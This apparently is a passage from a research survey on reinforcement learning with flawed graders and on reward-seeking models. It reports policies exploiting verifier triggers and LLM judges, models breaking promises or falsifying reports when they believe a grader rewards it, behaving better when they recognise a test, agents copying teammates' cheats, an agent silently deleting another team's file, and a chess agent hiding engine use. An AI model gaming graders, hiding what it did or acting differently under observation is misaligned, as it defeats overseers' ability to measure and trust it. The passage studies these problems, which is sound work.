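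A simple weighting shows why the FNR can be enough. Each pass gets a weight equal to the FNR, and each fail gets a weight equal to the FNR minus 1. With an FNR of 0.2, these are +0.2 and −0.8. A good answer passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, or zero. If the FPR is 0.1, a bad answer's average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8, or −0.7, which equals −*J*. On average, training makes bad answers less likely and has no direct effect on good ones, which become more likely as the bad ones decline. A different FPR changes the size of this effect but not its direction, as long as *J* is positive. Calculating the weights doesn't involve dividing by *J*, so they stay small even when the verifier is poor. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the forward correction learned faster than the backward one and remained stable under heavier noise.

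The two weights differ by 1, as the original scores do, so subtracting the group mean would turn them back into ordinary advantages. Gupta and Joshi note that this is why Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after the group normalization.

To estimate the FNR during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers the rules rejected (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi). Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and reject 600. If the small model rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and finds six correct, about 60 of the 600 were probably correct. The estimated FNR is then 60/460, or 13%. Because the rechecking continues throughout training, the estimate can change as the policy does, unlike one from a fixed calibration set.

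The estimate is sensitive to the small model's mistakes, because most rejected answers really are wrong. If the model accepts all 60 correct answers but also a tenth of the 540 wrong ones, it counts 114 answers as correct, and the estimated FNR rises from 13% to 22%. Such mistakes are common. Gupta and Joshi report a false-positive rate of 33.6% for one language-model verifier that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500.

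A developer can also use the second check to change the rewards directly, by passing any rejected answer that the small model accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a system, TinyV, that does this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer. Wrong rejections can be common. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

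When Cai and colleagues simulated false negatives that depended on an answer's format, the forward correction with rechecking scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without a correction. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. The forward correction has failed when the errors depended on the question, even when given the true error rates.

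## Training on graders that make the same mistakes every time

When a grader's errors are systematic, a policy can learn to produce whatever triggers them, such as a phrase, a format or a bug that the tests miss. The grader's error rates then change during training.

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer, and also any answer that contains a particular word. Its FNR is 0, and its FPR is the share of wrong answers that contain the word. If that share is 2% before training, *J* is 0.98, and the theory for random errors predicts almost normal learning. But answers with the word always pass, so training makes the word more common. *J* falls to 0.5 once half of the wrong answers contain it, and to 0 once all of them do. The *J* measured before training then no longer applies, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

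Error rates can also change when no model is exploiting the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhou and colleagues on a language-model verifier that had no answer key. Its false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the models writing the answers became stronger. False negatives can rise too. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that a rule-based mathematics checker rejected about 8% of the correct answers from strong reasoning models, a larger share than for weaker models. Strong models solve problems with more complicated answers, which the rules handle badly.

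### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) added different kinds of errors to a perfect verifier to see how each affects training. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and each step used 64 new questions with four answers per question. Because a computer can calculate the exact answers, the researchers could track the true score and the error rates throughout.

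Training had four outcomes. In ideal training, the verifier makes almost no errors and the true score rises quickly. In delayed training, the score rises more slowly but ends at about the same level. In a plateau, it stops rising well below that level, and in a collapse, it falls, often to almost nothing. The table shows the share of new questions that each trained model answered correctly.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
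|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
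| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%. Much of the later gain may come from answering more consistently, because lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised the untrained Qwen's score to 53.3%. "Delayed" also understates OLMo's shortfall, because its score of 80.0% was still 13.5 points below clean training when the run ended.

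Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used the formula marker, the policy stopped using it. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Its FNR started close to 1 and *J* close to 0, so the theory for random errors predicted no learning. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. Models can't avoid the errors this way when a verifier rejects every answer to a class of questions, because no change in the answers can earn a reward.

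Systematic false positives were more damaging. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. From then on nearly every answer passed, so nearly every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

### Why "Certainly" stalled training and "python" ruined it

Either word guarantees a pass, but the models learned to answer differently with each. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then worked through the sum as before. Once nearly every answer opened this way, learning stopped, but the models kept the arithmetic they had already learned. With "python", they wrote code for the calculation and, since they couldn't run it, made up the output. Training therefore reinforced a method that almost always gives the wrong number. In one example, the made-up result was −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637.

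Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a pattern's conditional advantage. They calculate the advantage that each answer would get from a perfect verifier, then average it over the answers that contain the pattern. Suppose exactly one of the four answers to each question is right. A right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If answers with the pattern are right 40% of the time, its conditional advantage is about +0.35. If they are right only 10% of the time, it is about −0.35.

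To test the idea, the researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo's answers. They then trained a separate model for each phrase, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase. These are four of the results.

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
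| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The model uses "to the result" when it describes an addition, so its working stayed sound when that phrase was rewarded. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the question, and rewarding it led the model to repeat those instructions without ever answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by", but it was half as common at the start, and rewarding it did no harm.

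A phrase that guarantees a pass can still fail to spread, because GRPO reinforces only answers that score above their group's average. The more of the other answers pass, the less a guaranteed pass is reinforced. If a phrase is rare and tends to come with wrong answers, correct answers may become common before the phrase does.

Results with unreliable triggers fit this explanation. When "python" earned a pass only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and training was nearly normal. At that rate, using the word lowers an answer's chance of passing once more than half of ordinary answers pass. When "python" worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps, and it finished below the normal level.

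The effect of a flaw can also depend on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so a verifier that accepted that word did no damage. But when the verifier accepted near misses, this model usually collapsed, while the other two only plateaued. The main results held for a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

### A lower error rate that did more harm

Suppose the right answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110. If it accepted only answers from 100 to 110, it would make fewer mistakes, because it would reject wrong answers below 100. When Egashira and colleagues halved the interval this way, training went worse, especially for OLMo.

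They suggest that the one-sided interval pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose a model's answers miss their target by up to 5 in either direction. With the wide interval, the model always passes if it aims at 100, so it has no reason to aim elsewhere. With the narrow interval, it passes only about half the time if it aims at 100, but always passes if it aims at 105. The narrow interval therefore rewards a consistent mistake, even though it has the lower FPR.

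### Answer keys that contain the model's own mistakes

An answer key can also be wrong in the same way every time. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the source of the random-reward gains described earlier, reported that a Qwen model could improve greatly even with such a key. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with labels meant to be wrong raised its MATH-500 score by 24.1 points, 5 fewer than training with correct labels. Rewarding any answer in the required format raised it by 13.8 points.

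Shao and colleagues argued that training on wrong labels brought out useful habits from pretraining, rather than teaching mathematics. One such habit was writing solutions as code without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to more than 90%. Writing code this way is much like the habit that ruined the arithmetic models, but in Qwen2.5-Math it goes with better answers. The effect of rewarding a behaviour therefore depends on how well the particular model performs when it behaves that way.

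Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the result for wrong labels. The labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong, but when Zhu and Kang examined 20 of them, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and GPT-5 compare the labels with the lists. They then removed the 16.4% of labels that GPT-5 judged correct, which left 12,769 problems. In a final random sample of 100, they found no mistakes in GPT-5's verdicts.

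A model trained only on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC. AIME and AMC are sets of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box, and when allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. The average drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

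Suppose the right answer to a question is 18 but it is labelled 12, and the model answers 18 in 30% of its attempts and 12 in 40%. Every correct answer fails, so the FNR is 1. Of the 70% of attempts that are wrong, four-sevenths pass, so the FPR is 0.57 and *J* is −0.57. The wrong labels used in training were the model's own mistakes, so they were easy to match, and the average training reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct labels. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop in which the model becomes more confident in errors it already makes.

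The theory for random errors predicts a complete collapse when *J* is negative, but the model trained on its own mistakes did not collapse. One likely reason is that each question had a different wrong answer. Learning to answer 12 to one question doesn't help the policy find the wrong answer that will pass on the next, whereas "python" would pass on all of them.

Zhu and Kang also tried unrelated numbers as labels, which lowered accuracy to 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's. This is consistent with the gain from random rewards, because nearly every answer fails when the label is an unrelated number, including the correct ones, while random rewards pass right and wrong answers equally often. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly distinguishes between rewards based on a verifier, on format alone, and on neither.

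### Why the corrections failed

Zhu and Kang then made half of the labels wrong and tried five methods that might help, including the forward correction given the true error rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels. None beat ordinary GRPO on the same noisy labels by more than 2 points on every benchmark.

The forward correction fails because correct answers always pass on half of the questions and always fail on the other half, while an FNR of 0.5 assumes that any correct answer has a 50% chance of failing. At this FNR, each pass gets a weight of +0.5 and each fail gets −0.5. On a question with a wrong label, every correct answer therefore gets −0.5 and the labelled mistake gets +0.5. No single error rate can fix this, because a fix requires identifying which questions have wrong labels.

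Real labelling mistakes had a similar effect. BIRD is a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%). They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected ones, and tested them on a corrected test set. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original examples. Models trained with the forward correction were still 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on the corrected examples.

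### Real gaps in a test suite

Zhang found much less harm from weak unit tests. After preregistering the main questions and analyses, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding it with either the few original tests for each task or the much larger set of extra tests from MBPP+. The two setups were otherwise the same, and each had five training runs of 400 steps.

Zhang then evaluated the models on 292 other tasks, always with extra tests. Models trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points was acceptable, and the whole interval is well below that.

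The original tests had still rewarded many mistakes. Their average training reward was 8.37 points higher than that of the extra tests, and about 15% of the programs they accepted failed the extra tests. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these programs and judged 47.6% to be wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Under an earlier version of the review rules, the share judged wrong was 68.8%. Even the extra tests therefore need checking before anyone uses them as the standard.

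The policy did not seem to learn to exploit the gaps in the tests. The share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed during training, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs for most of the recurring errors. In the most common case, the 55 wrong programs were all different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making but did not lead it to make new ones.

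Two other small models behaved similarly, and 800-step follow-up runs showed no growth in exploitation. For one of those models, however, the follow-up would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

The small gap is also less reassuring because training helped so little. With either set of tests, held-out scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on the others. The data only just rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the total gain.

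### What separates the three results

The table compares the planted words, the wrong mathematics labels and the weak tests.

| | Egashira and colleagues | Zhu and Kang | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of error | A word that guarantees a pass | Wrong answer keys | Too few unit tests |
| Do correct answers pass? | Yes | No | Nearly always |
| Does one habit work on every question? | Yes | No | No |
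| Size of the trained models | 1.7 and 7 billion parameters | 7 billion | 1 to 1.5 billion |
| Training steps | 500 | About 600 | 400 |
| Loss compared with clean training | 21 to 92 points | 8 to 10 points | 0.2 points |

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement in this literature to whether the policy can find and reproduce a grader's error. That fits the largest losses here, which came from a habit that worked on every task. A gap in the tests for one programming task lets wrong programs pass, but gives the policy nothing it can reuse on other tasks.

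Whether correct answers still pass also seems to matter. A wrong answer key gives the policy no reward for being right, whereas weak tests can pass both right and wrong programs, so correct programs still earn reward. In Zhang's main runs, only about 1% of the programs that passed the extra tests failed the original ones.

The amount of error also differed greatly. If 15% of the accepted programs failed the extra tests and about half of those were wrong, roughly 7% of Zhang's rewards went to bad code. Zhu and Kang's model lost only 1.5 points when 10% of its labels were wrong. These two error rates measure different things, but they suggest both studies would find a small loss at a similar level of error.

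Zhang's result therefore provides little evidence about larger models, longer tasks or graders with a flaw that can be exploited everywhere. It also doesn't cover models that reason about how their grader works.

### Finding the gaps before training

Zhang's experiment also showed that a developer can predict where weak tests will reward mistakes. For each task, Zhang drew 16 programs from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. The task's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If ten of the 16 pass the original tests and four of those ten fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4.

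These scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewards that went to failing programs in later training, and 0.79 after allowing for task difficulty. The correlations for the other two models were 0.81 and 0.70. On the 77 tasks that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of the accepted programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the errors.

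The audit is least reliable on hard tasks. If only one of the 16 programs passes the original tests and it also passes the extra ones, the measured leakiness is zero, but the true value could be almost anything. Programs from the training runs later exposed gaps in the tests for 74 tasks where the audit had found none. A developer could therefore keep running the stronger tests on a sample of answers during training, even if those tests are too slow to run on every answer.

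Other audits search for weaknesses deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe work in which Rajan used an automated attacker to look for wrong code changes that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) compares a verifier with a stricter one on the same answers and flags those that only the first accepts. It treats the stricter verifier as a practical stand-in for correctness, so it misses any error that both verifiers make.

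An attacker can find flaws that the model would rarely find by itself, whereas Zhang's samples show which mistakes the model already makes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) combines both kinds of evidence in a measure called exposure, which is how often the starting model writes a pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and passes 60% of the time receives about 1.5 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time receives about 0.7. The first should therefore spread sooner, even though the judge catches it more often.

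They tested this with seven judges and 14 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer to mathematics problems. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind of answer to take over had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only six. The policy exploited the judge only on hard questions, where other answers rarely pass, so a false pass gets a large advantage.

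These patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it on examples of them. Without this initial training, exploitation did not appear within 300 steps. Exposure predicts only the first takeover. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one.

### Accurate judges that are easy to exploit

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to its performance in training. Huang and colleagues graded mathematics answers with a rule-based checker and had a small language model recheck the answers the checker rejected. They then fine-tuned the model to make it a better judge. On test answers the checker had rejected, the model's recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose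 from 0.68 to 0.73.

But the better judge gave worse results in training. The policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with the original judge, 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge, and 55.0% with rules alone. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge had learned to write text that the judge wrongly accepted, so its training reward diverged from the grades that GPT-4o gave the same answers. In a separate test of deliberately bad answers, judges that write out their reasoning were easy to fool, whether or not they had been fine-tuned, while judges that return a verdict directly were much harder to fool.

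Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same starting policies for both judges. On the policy's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%. Yet on hard questions, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the meaningless patterns on more than 60% of questions, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. The accuracy test did not reveal this weakness because ordinary answers almost never contain such patterns.

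A stronger judge can reveal the problem if it doesn't share the weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a policy trained with Qwen3-4B as its judge soon earned high scores from that judge, but improved only slightly according to the much larger gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to grade like the larger model, the policy scored well with both, partly by manipulating them. For example, it rewrote the user's request as a list of specific requirements that its own answer happened to meet. The agreement between the two judges therefore didn't show that the answers were good.

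### Using a correct verifier some of the time

Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the flawed verifier with a correct one on some training steps. Using the correct verifier every tenth step was enough to restore most of the progress lost where the flaw had caused a plateau, but they needed it every second step where the flaw had caused a collapse.

In most cases, the policy still learned the trigger and the flawed verifier's false positive rate rose to 1. But once the flawed verifier passed every answer, it had no further effect on the policy, which then learned only from the steps that used the correct verifier. Developers usually accept a flawed grader because a correct one is too expensive to run on every answer, so if they had to use the correct one half the time, they would save at most half of that cost.

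## Models that act on what they believe the grader rewards

Every method so far assumes that a candidate would behave the same whoever grades it. This assumption fails if a model adjusts its behaviour to its grader, and even perfect grading can't fix that. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of the tasks where it expects a check and in 30% of those where it doesn't. A test that the model recognizes will measure 2%, even if every verdict is correct. But if the model expects a check on half of its real tasks, it will break the rule in 16% of its real tasks overall. Adding questions or human labels would only make the 2% estimate more precise, because the tested answers aren't a random sample of the model's behaviour on real tasks.

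Researchers call a model reward-seeking when it chooses its behaviour based on what it believes its grader rewards. A "belief" here is information in the model that guides its choices. Reward-seeking differs from a learned trigger, such as opening every answer with "Certainly", because a model can learn a trigger without representing a grader.

### Why good behaviour and reward-seeking look alike

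Suppose a grader rewards honest reports of unfinished work. A model that values honesty will write an honest report, and so will a model that acts only to get the grader's approval. Both get the same reward, so the reward does not steer training towards either motive.

When a model has learned the wrong goal, developers usually add training examples in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that this may not work against reward-seeking. Each new example comes with a grader, and a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on every example. If the grader is wrong, training favours the reward-seeker over a model with the right goal.

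A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is acting on what it believes the grader rewards. A user asked one version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and returned 4. Højmark and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they also measured how often two versions of o3 behaved this way on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The models reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted on the grader's preferences without mentioning them.

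Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because a capable model may treat the statement as a trick. GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. It may have done so to serve the user, or because it guessed that the real grader wanted that code.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on fictional documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos. They train two copies of the same model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code while another party, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, which don't mention either preference.

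For a feature *f*, such as building lists with Python's one-line "comprehensions" instead of loops, the measure is

grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the developer its opposite) − (rate of *f* when the grader prefers its opposite and the developer *f*)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer instead would have a negative gap. Any existing bias towards comprehensions would raise both rates, so it tends to cancel out. A gap of zero is ambiguous because the model may ignore both parties or give them equal weight.

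The second party is necessary because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In early experiments, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents in which European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions. A model given only a belief about what the grader prefers could likewise follow the grader only because it assumes that users want the same thing.

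Each set has about 4,600 documents, and each copy trains on two sets of equal size, one for each party. The documents describe what the parties prefer but never how AI models respond, since a model might imitate any response they described.

Differences between percentages are hard to compare when some rates are close to 0% or 100%. Højmark and colleagues therefore also calculate the gap in log-odds, the same scale as the score gaps in a Bradley–Terry model:

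Δ = ln(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂))

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two copies' rates. A rise from 46% to 54% gives a Δ of 0.32, while a rise from 90% to 98% gives 1.69, because the second rise multiplies the odds by more than five. The calculation adds one imaginary program with the feature and one without, to keep Δ finite when a feature appears in every program or none.

### How the gap grew during o3's training

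The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style and 14 sets of programming tasks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. On average, the grader gap trended upwards from early to late checkpoints, though more strongly on some tasks than others. Gaps between pairs of other parties, such as users and the leadership, stayed flat or changed much less, so the trend can't be explained only by the model becoming readier to follow any preference in its documents.

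A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
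|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so its standard error is 2 or 3 points. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended similarly on its beliefs in a second test, where it faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports.

An evaluator who tested only the late checkpoint's second copy would correctly report that it kept 91% of its promises. That figure would predict very poorly how the same checkpoint behaves when it holds the opposite belief about what the grader rewards.

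Before it was given any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. The documents about finishing the task therefore changed little, and those about honesty produced most of the gap between the two copies. One explanation is that the model already expected graders to reward finishing the task. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, whatever the grader preferred.

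### Tests on models with known dispositions

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. The version trained to please users showed smaller gaps than the others, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

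*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a companion post by Højmark and colleagues, reports a separate check on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

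The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a broader tendency to satisfy graders. Cheating and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well because it expects the grader to reward that.

These checks show that the method detects strong dispositions that researchers deliberately trained. They are weaker evidence that it can measure faint ones accurately, as the small gaps for the user-pleasing version suggest.

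### What the gap leaves uncertain

The method depends on the models learning what the documents say, but on some tasks they often failed to recall it. A small gap can therefore mean that a model learned the documents poorly, rather than that the grader's preferences don't affect its behaviour. The researchers matched the documents for length, variety and tone but can't rule out that some other difference favoured one party.

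Learning could also explain part of the trend. After more training in graded environments, a model may have a clearer concept of a grader, so documents about graders may affect it more. The flat results for other parties don't rule this out, because the model's understanding could have improved only for graders. The error bars don't settle the question either, since they show variation between answers, not between repeated rounds of fine-tuning.

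The o3 checkpoints were intermediate versions without safety training, so the 87% is weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released. The 33-point gap in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b is better evidence about released models, but it concerns only coding style. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

A model may also care about something close to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that would want to be deployed regardless of their reward. If such a model believed that the company's leadership decided which models to deploy, it might side with the leadership over the grader. Its gap might then be small or negative, even though it was still adjusting its behaviour to whoever was assessing it.

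Agents can also pick up beliefs about a grader while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

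Beliefs about the grader can't explain all of this, because most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. Where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Some agents may simply have imitated their teammates. Whatever the cause, agents that share a record don't give independent results. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An evaluator who treated these as 256 independent results would greatly overstate the precision of the test.

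### Knowing that it is a test

A model has to recognize a test before it can adjust to it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3 became more likely to recognize alignment tests during the same kind of capabilities training. The share of these tests in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. The model also reasoned more about oversight in general, even on a test where the length of its reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain this broader rise.

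Newer measurements use the model's internal activity as well as its words. In Anthropic's audits of its Claude models, an investigator examines each transcript with tools that read this activity, and a judge then scores how much awareness of being tested shaped the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

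If we know only how often a model recognizes a test, we can calculate the largest effect this could have on its behaviour, but not the actual effect. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of all test runs and recognizes the test in 43% of them. If it never cheats when it recognizes the test, it cheats in 5/57, or 8.8%, of the other runs, which is the highest rate possible. If it instead recognizes the test in 95% of runs, it could be cheating in every run where it doesn't. A low cheating rate therefore tells us less about how models behave when they don't recognize a test as they get better at recognizing tests.

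### Two readings of a low cheating rate

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results suggesting that some of the newest models rarely cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported rates of 4.1% each for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

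The test counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives one example, in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Carelessness could produce the same result, so the cheating rate isn't a direct measure of reward-seeking.

A low rate may mean that a model has little inclination to cheat anywhere. It may also mean that the model recognizes the scenarios as tests, or has learned what such tests reward, and behaves differently elsewhere. OpenAI faced this uncertainty with o3. On the test about falsifying reports, the rate of misaligned actions was 95.2% late in capabilities training but only 0.7% in the released model. Written reasoning about oversight also fell, from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the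 model had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested the difference more directly. The experiment used a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The table shows how often each model took the shortcut.

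| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Both readings seem partly right. Fable 5.2 cheated 23 points less than its predecessor even without the line. With the line, the improvement was 46 points, so an evaluator whose test was obvious would have seen twice as much progress. But this was a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line may also have worked as an instruction, by hinting that the evaluator cared about how the model reached its result. The 34% isn't necessarily the rate in ordinary use, because the model may have suspected a test without being told.

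The choice of tasks also affects the results. On peralice's wider benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated roughly 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10%, whereas their rates were the same in Gray Swan's results.

Graders can also miss cheating. The UK AI Security Institute detects it with an automatic monitor and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. People can miss it too. When peralice first skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but the descriptions turned out not to match the code. A calibration set labelled from the descriptions alone would have counted the grader's correct verdicts as errors.

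### When the instructions are unclear

Some apparent cheating occurs because the evaluator and the model interpret the instructions differently. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model played chess against a strong program. The instructions described a test of "your ability to play chess" but didn't forbid using a chess engine, which the model could reach from its working environment. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this use in its final answers.

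Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a definition: doing the task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition didn't mention engines or tools. Astra played five games without using the engine and lost them all. The samples are small, but the 95% Wilson intervals for the rate of engine use don't overlap. They are 84% to 100% with the original instructions and 0% to 43% with the definition.

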